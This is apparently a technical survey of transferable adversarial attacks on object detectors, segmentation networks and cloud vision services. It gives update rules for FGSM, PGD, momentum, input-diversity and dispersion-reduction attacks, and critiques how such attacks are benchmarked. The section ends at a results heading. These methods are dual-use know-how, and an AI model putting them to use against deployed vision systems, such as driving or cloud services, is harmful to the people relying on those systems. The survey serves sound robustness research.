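# Transferable adversarial attacks on object detectors, segmentation models and cloud vision services

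## Perturbations, detectors, segmentation networks and the scores used

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a neural network fail. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, which give each image a single label. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) reproduce a typical case in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, then mislabels it after an attack changes the pixel values by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The two images look the same to a person.

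Adversarial perturbations can damage the output of both object detectors and semantic segmentation networks. A detector draws a box around each object and names it; a segmentation network assigns every pixel a class, such as road or person. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, presented DAG, which *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) identifies as the first attack on both tasks. They also found that a perturbation computed on one network sometimes damages the output of another, an effect called transfer. Transfer matters most when a network's owner keeps its weights private, as sellers of cloud vision services generally do, because an outsider can then compute perturbations only on a different network. Most research on transfer concerns classifiers, and the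 2026 paper notes that detection and segmentation have received comparatively little attention.

### The perturbation and its budget

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, and each number lies between 0 and 255. If x is the image and δ the perturbation, the perturbed image is x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any one of these numbers may change:

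max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The L-infinity limit caps how much each pixel value can change. Under a budget of 8 out of 255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and under a budget of 16, anything from 104 to 136. These shifts are about 3% and 6% of the full range, and papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write them as 0.031 and 0.063. Neither shift would be noticeable on a single pixel. The attacker's freedom comes from the number of values that can change. A colour image of 600 by 600 pixels has 1.08 million values, and the perturbation can raise or lower each one independently.

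A perturbation budget sets only an upper limit, so two perturbations with similar budgets can look quite different. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran several attacks on the same detector. The largest change to any pixel was 0.031 in one attack and 0.024 in another. The first altered about 98% of the pixels and the second about 49%. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original, the first scored 0.862 and the second 0.999.

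The damage comes from a perturbation's pattern, and its size alone does little harm. Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of finished perturbations, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. The intact perturbation cut one detector's accuracy score from 69.14% to 5.92%, while the shuffled one only lowered it to 68.68%. The attack fits the pattern to one particular set of weights, and research on transfer studies whether the same pattern also works against models with other weights.

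### Surrogate models, target models and transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the target model (the network under attack) and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing or decreasing it slightly would raise the network's error. The attacker changes all the values a little in those directions, recomputes the gradient and repeats, staying within the budget throughout.

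A black-box attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients. The attacker can send the target many slightly different images, each submission being a query, and adjust the perturbation according to the outputs. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a long run of queries may expose the attacker. The alternative is to carry out a white-box attack on a network the attacker does have, called the surrogate model, and submit only the finished image to the target.

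Authors use these words differently. Both surveys add a "grey-box" class for partial knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues use it for any transfer between two versions of the same detector that differ only in input resolution, training data or backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), and keep "black-box" for transfer to a different detection algorithm. Other papers call all of it black-box. A reader therefore has to check how the surrogate and target actually differed, because attacks transfer much more easily between similar models.

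| What differs | Example of surrogate and target |
|---|---|
| Resolution | Faster R-CNN at 600 × 600 pixels; the same network at 800 × 800 |
| Training dataset | Faster R-CNN with training images from 2007; the same design with images from 2007 and 2012 |
| Backbone | YOLOv3 on a Darknet53 backbone; YOLOv3 on a MobileNet backbone |
| Model | SSD; Faster R-CNN |
| Task | Faster R-CNN, a detector; FCN, a segmentation network |

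Resolution is on the list because many detectors accept images of several sizes, whereas the classifiers in this literature usually take one fixed size. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and a perturbation must still work afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues also count it as transfer when a single perturbation works on many different images. This is a separate property, usually called universal perturbation, and it can hold for one network without holding for any other.

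An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong output. For detectors, Chow and colleagues distinguish attacks that make objects vanish, attacks that fabricate objects, and attacks that put a chosen wrong label on a real object. The choice also affects transfer. In one of their examples, a perturbation that made all objects vanish for one detector also fooled a second detector but caused a different error.

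### The parts of a detector

Most detectors begin with a backbone, which turns the image into feature maps. These are grids of numbers, coarser than the image, that describe what each region contains. A common backbone, ResNet, ends with a map that has one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction, so a 640 by 640 image becomes a 20 by 20 grid. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, describe it as common practice to pretrain the backbone on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, and then tune it on detection data. Segmentation networks and detectors of quite different designs therefore often use the same few backbones. This is one reason to expect attacks to transfer between them, although a shared backbone does not guarantee it.

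A map with cells 32 pixels wide is good for recognising what is present but poor for small objects. Lin and colleagues addressed this with a feature pyramid built from the backbone's maps at 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels per cell. Starting from the coarsest map, the network repeatedly doubles the map's size and adds it to the next finer one, so that every level has both detail and some information about the object's category. The detector then predicts large boxes from the coarse levels and small boxes from the fine ones. The pyramid raised the average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector by 2.3 points on the standard COCO benchmark.

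*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) next finds candidate boxes by sliding a small network over the feature map. At each position, the network considers nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, so a typical map of about 2,400 positions has some 21,600 anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit. The best candidates become region proposals, and 300 per image were enough for good accuracy. A second stage then takes the features inside each proposal and outputs a class and a refined box.

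Several proposals usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes other boxes of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

To train all this, a developer minimises a sum of errors, which Chow and colleagues write as

L = L_obj + L_bbox + L_class

for objectness, box position and class. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to make L small. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image, within the budget, to make one or more of the three terms large.

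Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. One-stage detectors such as YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet skip the region proposal stage and predict classes and boxes directly at every grid position. They are faster, but *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) reports that YOLO placed its boxes less accurately than two-stage detectors, especially on small objects. According to *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022), region proposals reduce the candidates to one or two thousand, mostly by discarding background, while a one-stage detector has to process a much larger set. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced RetinaNet, which addresses this problem by giving easy background examples less weight in training. An attack that works by corrupting region proposals cannot use a one-stage detector as its surrogate, because there are no proposals to corrupt.

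*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector without most of the hand-designed components of earlier ones. DETR keeps the backbone and passes its feature map to a transformer, a type of network in which every position can use information from every other. The transformer also receives a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries (unrelated to the queries an attacker sends), and turns each into either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the best overall match, so a second box on the same object counts as an error. This teaches DETR to avoid duplicates, and it needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. It did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects and worse on small ones.

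### Segmentation networks

Like a detector, a semantic segmentation network starts from a backbone, but it classifies pixels instead of boxes. In the usual pipeline described by Xie and colleagues, the network computes a map of class scores at reduced resolution and enlarges it to the size of the image. Each pixel takes the class with the highest score, so a 500 by 375 pixel photograph receives 187,500 labels. The network predicts no boxes or objectness scores, and its basic training loss sums an ordinary classification error over the pixels.

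A segmentation network needs the surrounding image to classify a patch of grey as road, wall or sky. FCN, PSPNet and the DeepLab series, the designs that recur in attack papers, differ a good deal in how they use this context. PSPNet and DeepLab use atrous convolution, a filter with gaps between its sampling points that covers a wider area without losing resolution. Later DeepLab versions combine several such filters of different widths.

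### Scores

Whether a detector has found an object depends on how well its box fits the true one. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If one is the predicted box and the other is the true box, the prediction counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as two errors, a false box and a missed object.

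The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, an evaluator sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. If 8 of the first 10 dog boxes are correct and the images contain 16 dogs, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5. Average precision is the mean of precision at evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

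mAP depends on the IoU threshold. Evaluations on the older PASCAL VOC benchmark usually use 0.5. The main COCO score averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the shifted box above would pass only the first four. *Object Detection in 20 Years* gives both scores for the same detector: 59.1% at 0.5 and 36.2% averaged. An attack that only nudges boxes will therefore look stronger under the COCO score than under the VOC one. Papers also use different names for these scores. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the score averaged over thresholds and call the single-threshold score AP, while Chow and colleagues use "mAP" for the mean over classes.

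Segmentation is usually scored by mIoU, which applies the same ratio to pixels. For each class, the number of pixels that both the network and the true labelling assign to the class is divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the mean of these ratios over classes. A rare class counts as much as a common one, so an attack that makes the network miss every bicycle can lower mIoU more than one that makes it mislabel the edges of the road.

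Attack success rate has the least settled definition of the scores. For a classifier, it is the share of perturbed images that get a wrong label, or the chosen wrong label if the attack is targeted. For detectors, Chow and colleagues define it separately for each goal. When the attack should make objects vanish, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers any longer. When the attack should fabricate objects, it is the share of images with more detections than before. Nguyen and colleagues cite another study that counts an image as a success only if every box in it has disappeared. If each image holds five objects and an attack removes four, the success rate is 80% under Chow and colleagues' definition for vanishing objects and zero under the other study's. The rate also depends on the IoU threshold. If a perturbation moves a box by 2 pixels, as in the example, and the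 threshold is 0.75, the object counts as vanished although the detector still finds it and labels it correctly.

### Datasets

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, collected 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and defined 91 types of object. The detection benchmark uses 80 of them, and *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the number of labelled objects as 1.5 million. The 2017 edition has 118,000 training and 5,000 validation images, with an average of 7 objects per image and a maximum of 63. The organisers do not release the labels of the standard test set, so researchers often evaluate on the validation images.

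PASCAL VOC is older and smaller than COCO. It has 20 object classes (21 in segmentation, where background counts as a class), and its 2007 detection test set has 4,952 images. A detector trained on VOC cannot predict traffic lights or stop signs, which are COCO classes. If the surrogate and target were trained on different datasets, a targeted attack can therefore only aim at a label that both datasets include.

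Cityscapes is used mainly for segmentation. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded its street scenes in 50 cities (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) lists 5,000 images with fine labels, 20,000 with coarse labels, and 30 classes. Experiments commonly use 19 of the classes and the finely labelled images, which *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images* (2021) divides into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing.

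### Why transfer is harder here than in classification

An attacker with access to a detector's weights can reduce its accuracy to almost nothing. Chow and colleagues cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 67.37% to 2.64%. The same perturbed images lowered the mAP of another detector, SSD, only from 76.11% to 75.80%.

Segmentation networks and detectors are harder to attack than classifiers partly because they make more decisions. An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, whereas an attack on a segmentation network has to change most of the pixel labels before the mIoU collapses. Detectors look harder still. Xie and colleagues observe that an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, and the exact count for a 500 by 375 photograph is almost nine billion. No detector examines them all, but perturbing the image changes which boxes the network proposes,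 and it may classify the new ones correctly even if the attack made it misclassify all the old ones. They conclude that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, but their iteration counts support this only in part. The attack needed an average of 32 and 54 steps for two segmentation networks and 47 and 41 for two detectors, and where both tasks used the same VGG backbone, the detector took fewer steps.

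Detectors also combine several losses. A perturbation that lowers objectness scores on the surrogate may not change the target's class scores, and an attack on region proposals has nothing to disrupt in a target that doesn't use them. Chow and colleagues argue that localisation and classification also influence each other, which makes detection more than repeated classification.

Context is the third obstacle, and the evidence for it is weaker. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, observe that networks segment a bicycle more accurately when somebody is riding it. If a perturbation spoils the features of the bicycle, the rider can still supply enough information for the target to label it correctly. They add that different networks respond to different parts of the same picture, so a perturbation overfits to the regions its surrogate relies on. Their direct evidence for both claims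 consists of example images, which show attack results with and without the background and heat maps from four segmentation networks. Better but indirect support comes from an attack they designed to break up context, which raised transfer success by 8.55% on average over the best earlier methods. But that attack also feeds the surrogate many varied versions of each image, which could improve transfer by itself, so the gain does not show how much of the difficulty comes from context.

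## The baseline attacks and what makes a comparison fair

Papers on transfer compare each new attack with the same few older ones. FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI come from image classification, while SegPGD and CosPGD adapt PGD to segmentation. All of them compute a gradient of the surrogate's loss and use it to change the pixel values within the budget. They differ in which gradient they compute and how they turn it into a step.

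### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. If L is the surrogate's loss and ∇L(x) its gradient at the image x, the perturbed image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the whole budget, however small its gradient. For a targeted attack, L measures the error relative to the chosen wrong label, and the step is subtracted instead of added.

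The gradient describes the loss only close to x, so a step of full size can overshoot. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes T small steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here, clip sets any value outside the budget or the range from 0 to 255 to the nearest permitted value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same rule but normally starts from the image plus random noise within the budget.

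### Momentum

MI-FGSM keeps a running sum g of the gradients so far and takes the sign of that sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The term ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same total weight. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, the attack reduces to I-FGSM. The usual value is 1, which keeps all earlier gradients at full weight.

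In this example, three grey pixels have original values of 120, 60 and 200, the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and μ = 1. The attack has made four steps and now makes its fifth.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after four steps | 124 | 56 | 208 |
| Running sum g₄ | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| New gradient | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| New gradient divided by 0.04 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
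| Running sum g₅ | 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Step | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Value after clipping | 126 | 54 | 208 |

The new gradient alone would lower the first pixel to 122, but the earlier gradients outweigh it, so the pixel rises to 126. The third pixel would rise to 210, but it is already at the limit of its perturbation budget, so it stays at 208.

Momentum steadies the update direction, so a gradient direction that appears in only one step has less influence on the result. A variant called NI-FGSM computes the gradient at xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, which is slightly ahead of xₜ in the direction of the running sum gₜ.

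### Random resizing and smoothed gradients

DIM, the diverse inputs method, replaces ∇L(xₜ) with the gradient computed on a randomly transformed copy of the image. With probability p, often 0.5, it resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros to a fixed size; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The perturbation then has to work at many slightly different scales and positions. DIM usually includes momentum, and papers tend to call the version without it DI.

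TI, the translation-invariant method (also TIM), aims at a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so TI approximates the result by smoothing a single gradient with a kernel W, usually a Gaussian:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇L(xₜ)))

The convolution W ∗ ∇L replaces each gradient entry with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Neighbouring pixels then mostly move in the same direction, which makes the perturbation blotchy instead of grainy. TI combines easily with the other attacks and is commonly paired with DIM, as TI-DIM.

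*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) ran all of these on one surrogate, a ResNet-50 classifier, with a budget of 16. Their DIM and TIM both include momentum, so MI-FGSM is the right reference for them. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, Swin is a vision transformer, and DiffPure is a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations.

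| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 13.3 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 19.9 |
| TIM | 97.8 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 32.3 |

Taking small steps doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other target. Momentum more than makes up for that drop on the three undefended targets, and random resizing raises the success rate much further. TIM does about the same as MI-FGSM on the convolutional networks and worse on Swin, but it does far better than every other attack here on DiffPure. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on the choice of baseline and target.

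### SegPGD and CosPGD

PGD applies to segmentation if L is the mean loss over all pixels. The usual loss for a pixel is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *SegPGD* that this loss keeps growing after the pixel has flipped to a wrong class, although the attacker gains nothing by making a wrong pixel more wrong. The wrong pixels also dominate the gradient. The gradient with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p, so it is about ten times as large for a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 as for a correct one with p = 0.9.

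SegPGD splits the pixels into those still right and those already wrong, and weights the two groups differently:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss of right pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T at step t

In a ten-step attack, λ rises from 0 at the first step to 0.45 at the last. The attack first concentrates on the pixels it has yet to fool, and by the end it weights fooled and unfooled pixels almost equally. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well, because fooled pixels are then ignored and can revert to being classified correctly. According to Gu and colleagues, DAG is equivalent to keeping λ at 0, apart from minor differences.

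Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split. A tiny change in a pixel's probabilities can turn it from right to wrong, its weight then jumps, and the direction of the update fluctuates from step to step. CosPGD instead weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Since the label is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the weight simplifies to

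w = p_true / √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_M²)

for M classes. The next table applies the three rules to four pixels in a problem with three classes, the first of which is the true one.

| Class probabilities | PGD | SegPGD, step 1 of 10 | SegPGD, step 10 of 10 | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 (right) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 (right) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
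| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The two middle pixels are nearly identical, but SegPGD starts by giving one full weight and the other none, while CosPGD gives them similar weights. This refinement makes the attack stronger on the surrogate itself. When Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC, PGD reduced its mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero.

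### Why a strong attack may transfer poorly

In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran PGD and SegPGD for ten steps with a budget of 8, using three networks on VOC and three on Cityscapes. SegPGD transferred worse than plain PGD in all 12 pairs of surrogate and target. For instance, with a DeepLabv3 surrogate on VOC, PGD cut the mIoU of a DeepLabv3+ network to 42.3%, while SegPGD cut it only to 56.6%.

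SegPGD was also weaker than PGD on all six surrogates here, which contradicts its inventors' findings, so these results don't quite show that a strong attack can transfer badly. I-FGSM's poor transfer is better evidence of that, as is a comparison in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, where CosPGD beat SegPGD on both surrogates but did worse in all 16 transfers to other networks.

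The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting to the surrogate. He and colleagues compare making a perturbation to training a network, with the surrogate as the training data and the target as the test data. In this analogy, random resizing corresponds to data augmentation, and momentum to a better optimiser. Wang and colleagues add that perturbations tend to transfer better from flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little.

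SegPGD and CosPGD put less weight on a pixel once the surrogate misclassifies it, which may also hurt transfer. If the surrogate only just gets the pixel wrong, the target may still classify it correctly. PGD keeps pushing the pixel, which is wasted effort on the surrogate but adds a margin that might keep it misclassified on another network. This explanation would fit the results above, but none of those comparisons isolates it from other causes.

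### What has to be equal

Authors normally give all attacks the same budget ε, but ε only caps the change to each pixel value. He et al. also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio of their perturbed images, from which one can calculate the root-mean-square change per pixel value. For the DeepLabv3 surrogate on VOC, with a cap of 8, it is about 7.9 for FGSM, 5.8 for NI-FGSM, 2.6 for both PGD and DI, and 1.3 for DAG.

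NI-FGSM transferred best of the single attacks, cutting the DeepLabv3+ network's score to 26.1%, against 42.3% for PGD. But its perturbation was more than twice as large as PGD's, and it is unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from size. DI cut the score to 29.3% with a perturbation no larger than PGD's, which is arguably more impressive. DAG may have transferred poorly in the same tables partly because it used so little of the budget.

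The perturbed image should also be a real image file. Some studies test on floating-point values that ordinary image files can't store, and Wang and colleagues recommend saving the image as PNG or JPG before testing.

The number and size of steps matter at least as much, especially in segmentation. Gu and colleagues used PGD to attack a PSPNet on Cityscapes whose training included perturbed images. Its mIoU was 28.79% after 10 steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. Using too few steps can also reverse a ranking of models. Agnihotri and colleagues found that PSPNet looks more robust than DeepLabV3 under three steps of SegPGD but less robust under five or more.

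A paper that gives its own attack 100 steps and leaves the baselines at their usual 10 or 20 will exaggerate its gain. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* by running each baseline at its default settings and again at the settings used for their own attack. The latter made nearly all the baselines stronger. The number of gradient computations is a better measure of effort than the number of steps, because one attack may average the gradients of 20 altered copies at each step while another computes only one gradient.

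The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. When He and colleagues attacked DeepLabv3 on VOC, using PGD on a DeepLabv3+ surrogate reduced the target's score to 35.6%. Switching the attack to DI reduced it to 25.5%, while keeping PGD and switching the surrogate to an FCN reduced it to 19.9%, though with a somewhat larger perturbation.

Models with the same network name may also have different weights. Wang and colleagues note that the torchvision library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones. A difference like this may explain why two papers report different results for the same baseline. With the same cap and step size, Gu and colleagues report that 100 steps of PGD reduce DeepLabV3 on VOC to 2.85%, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues got no lower than 6.79% in runs of up to 100 steps. Copying a baseline score from an earlier paper is therefore risky.

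Differences in image resolution also make results hard to compare. He and colleagues left the Cityscapes test images at full size, while the spatial alignment paper shrank its images to 768 by 768 pixels, so their SegPGD scores are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues made perturbations at 224 by 224 pixels on two surrogates and at 299 by 299 on a third, so image size may explain part of any difference between those surrogates.

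A score after an attack also means little without the target's clean score. In the tests by He and colleagues, FGSM cut DeepLabv3+'s score by 34% relative to its clean score, and the FCN's by 29%. The FCN still ended lower, at 46.3% against 51.3%, because its clean score was much lower.

The last control is random noise of the same size, which shows how much of the damage any disturbance of that size would do. Matching the cap is again not enough, because noise drawn uniformly between −8 and 8 has a root-mean-square size of only 4.6, whereas an FGSM perturbation with a cap of 8 has a size of about 8. A fair control for FGSM would randomly add 8 to or subtract 8 from each pixel value. For other attacks, shuffling the finished perturbation, as Xie and colleagues did with DAG, matches the size exactly.

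### Classifier attacks under one protocol

Wang and colleagues review more than 100 transfer attacks on image classifiers and compare them under shared settings. They use 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 16 and a step size of 1.6, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Most attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets are three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

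Several newer methods did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which adjusts the momentum update using gradients from points near the image, averaged 52.7%. Two later gradient-based attacks, AdaMSI-FGM and AI-FGTM, averaged only 39.9% and 36.3%, and AI-FGTM did worse than even plain MI-FGSM, at 38.3%. Among attacks that transform the image, LPM, ATTA and MaskBlock all averaged about 40%, below the 49.6% of DIM, the first method of that kind. Wang and colleagues blame poorly chosen baselines. Some researchers had compared a new image transformation with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker, so the new method looked like an advance. OPS, the best transformation attack, was a real advance, averaging 91.2%.

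Targeted attacks transferred far less well. Most almost never got past four of the five defences, although several beat the fifth, HGD, more than half the time. The review names Everywhere Attack as the best targeted method based on transformations, but L2T, a method designed for untargeted attacks, averages 56.6% in the same table, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere Attack.

The benchmark's averages include results on the surrogate, which raises the scores of attacks that overfit to it. I-FGSM trails FGSM by only 2.6 points in the published averages, but by 7 points when the surrogate is excluded. Attacks with the same number of steps can also require different amounts of computation, and Wang and colleagues themselves urge researchers to report how much their attacks use.

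The result tables also have no row for unperturbed images. Against one adversarially trained classifier, all 27 gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7% and 49.7%, and I-FGSM, which transfers badly almost everywhere, scored lowest. The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, so much of I-FGSM's 39.7% probably comes from images that the classifier would misclassify without an attack.

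The benchmark covers only classifiers, so its ranking may not hold for detectors or segmentation networks. He and colleagues found no standard settings for segmentation and had to rerun every attack themselves. Random noise is the control most often missing from this literature. The main tables of He and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues omit it, as does the Cityscapes table of the spatial alignment paper. The main COCO and VOC tables of Lu and colleagues also omit clean scores. For example, they show that PGD on a VGG-16 surrogate left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 9.7 on COCO, but not the detector's score on the same images before the attack. Of these tables, only those of He and colleagues show how much of the perturbation budget each attack used.

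## Dispersion reduction and other attacks on internal features

The baseline attacks all raise a loss computed from the surrogate's output, which ties the perturbation to the surrogate's task. An attack on internal features instead changes a feature map inside the surrogate. Early and middle layers mostly respond to simple patterns, such as edges and textures, that are useful for almost any visual task. Disrupting these features may therefore also affect networks with quite different outputs.

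### Lowering the spread of a feature map

Lu and colleagues built dispersion reduction (DR) on this idea. They compare it to lowering the contrast of a photograph, which makes objects hard to tell from their background. DR does the same to a feature map, and measures its "contrast" by the standard deviation of its values:

1. Run the image through an ImageNet classifier and take the feature map of one middle layer.
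2. Compute the standard deviation of all the values in that map.
3. Compute the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
4. Clip the result to the perturbation budget and repeat.

The attack uses neither the image's label nor a task loss, so any public classifier can serve as the surrogate. The published algorithm subtracts the gradient without a step size, but for the COCO and VOC experiments Lu and colleagues give a step size of 4 and 100 steps. If each step moves a pixel value by 4, as it would in PGD, the value can reach the budget of 16 after four steps. Their tests on Google Cloud Vision used the Adam optimiser instead.

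Lu and colleagues attacked eleven layers of VGG-16 one at a time and tested the images on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DeepLabv3. Attacks on the middle layers lowered mAP and mIoU the most, and also reduced the standard deviation of the layer's features the most. They explain that the perturbation budget leaves little room to reduce the standard deviation in the early layers, while in the late layers it is small to begin with. An attacker could therefore choose the layer where the standard deviation falls furthest on the surrogate, without testing any target.

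For VGG-16 they chose conv3-3, the last layer of the third of five blocks, and they chose middle layers in the other surrogates too. They ran this study on VOC validation images and on targets that also appear in the main results. This may slightly favor DR, since the baselines have no layer to tune.

### Why a flatter map should lower the correct output

Lu and colleagues support the method with a simplified model. Let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the features and ā their mean, and suppose that the rest of the network is linear, so that the correct class receives the output y = w · a for some weights w. The standard deviation is

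s = √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) )

and its derivative with respect to one feature is

∂s/∂aᵢ = (aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1) · s)

Features above the mean have a positive derivative and those below it a negative one. A step of size α against the gradient therefore pulls every feature towards the mean. The output changes by

Δy = −α · w · (a − ā) / ((n − 1) · s) = −α · Cov(w, a) / s

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the larger weights tend to fall on the larger features. In that case the correct output falls.

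The paper prints a different constant, Δy = −2α · √(n − 1) · Cov(w, a) / s. It sets up the calculation as a step along the gradient, and for such a step this is too large by a factor of 2√(n − 1). The text also describes α as the magnitude of the change in the features. If α is the length of that change, the √(n − 1) is right and only the 2 is wrong. The 2 comes from differentiating the square, but differentiating the square root contributes a factor of one half that cancels it. The sign is correct in either case.

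A small example, with a = (4, 0, 0, 0) and w = (1, 0, 0, 0), shows how much the argument proves. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is √(12/3) = 2 and the covariance is 1, so the correct class's output falls by α/2. (The printed formula would give 1.73α.) The table shows the features as α grows and adds two wrong classes, B with weights (0, 1, 0, 0) and C with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
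|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Each other feature | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Output of the correct class | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of class B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Output of class C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correct class has a higher output than class B until the feature map is completely flat, when the two tie. Class C overtakes the correct class once the standard deviation has fallen by more than two thirds. A fall in the correct class's output therefore does not by itself prove a misclassification, because the result also depends on the other classes, which the argument leaves out.

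The argument has other gaps, so the case for DR rests on the experiments. Lu and colleagues infer that the covariance is positive because w · a is large for the correct class, but a large product doesn't imply a positive covariance. Class C has a product of 2 and a covariance of zero, so flattening the features leaves its output unchanged. The layers after conv3-3 are also far from linear. And the attacker changes pixels, so the features can't all move freely towards the mean as they do in the model.

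### Results on COCO, VOC and ImageNet

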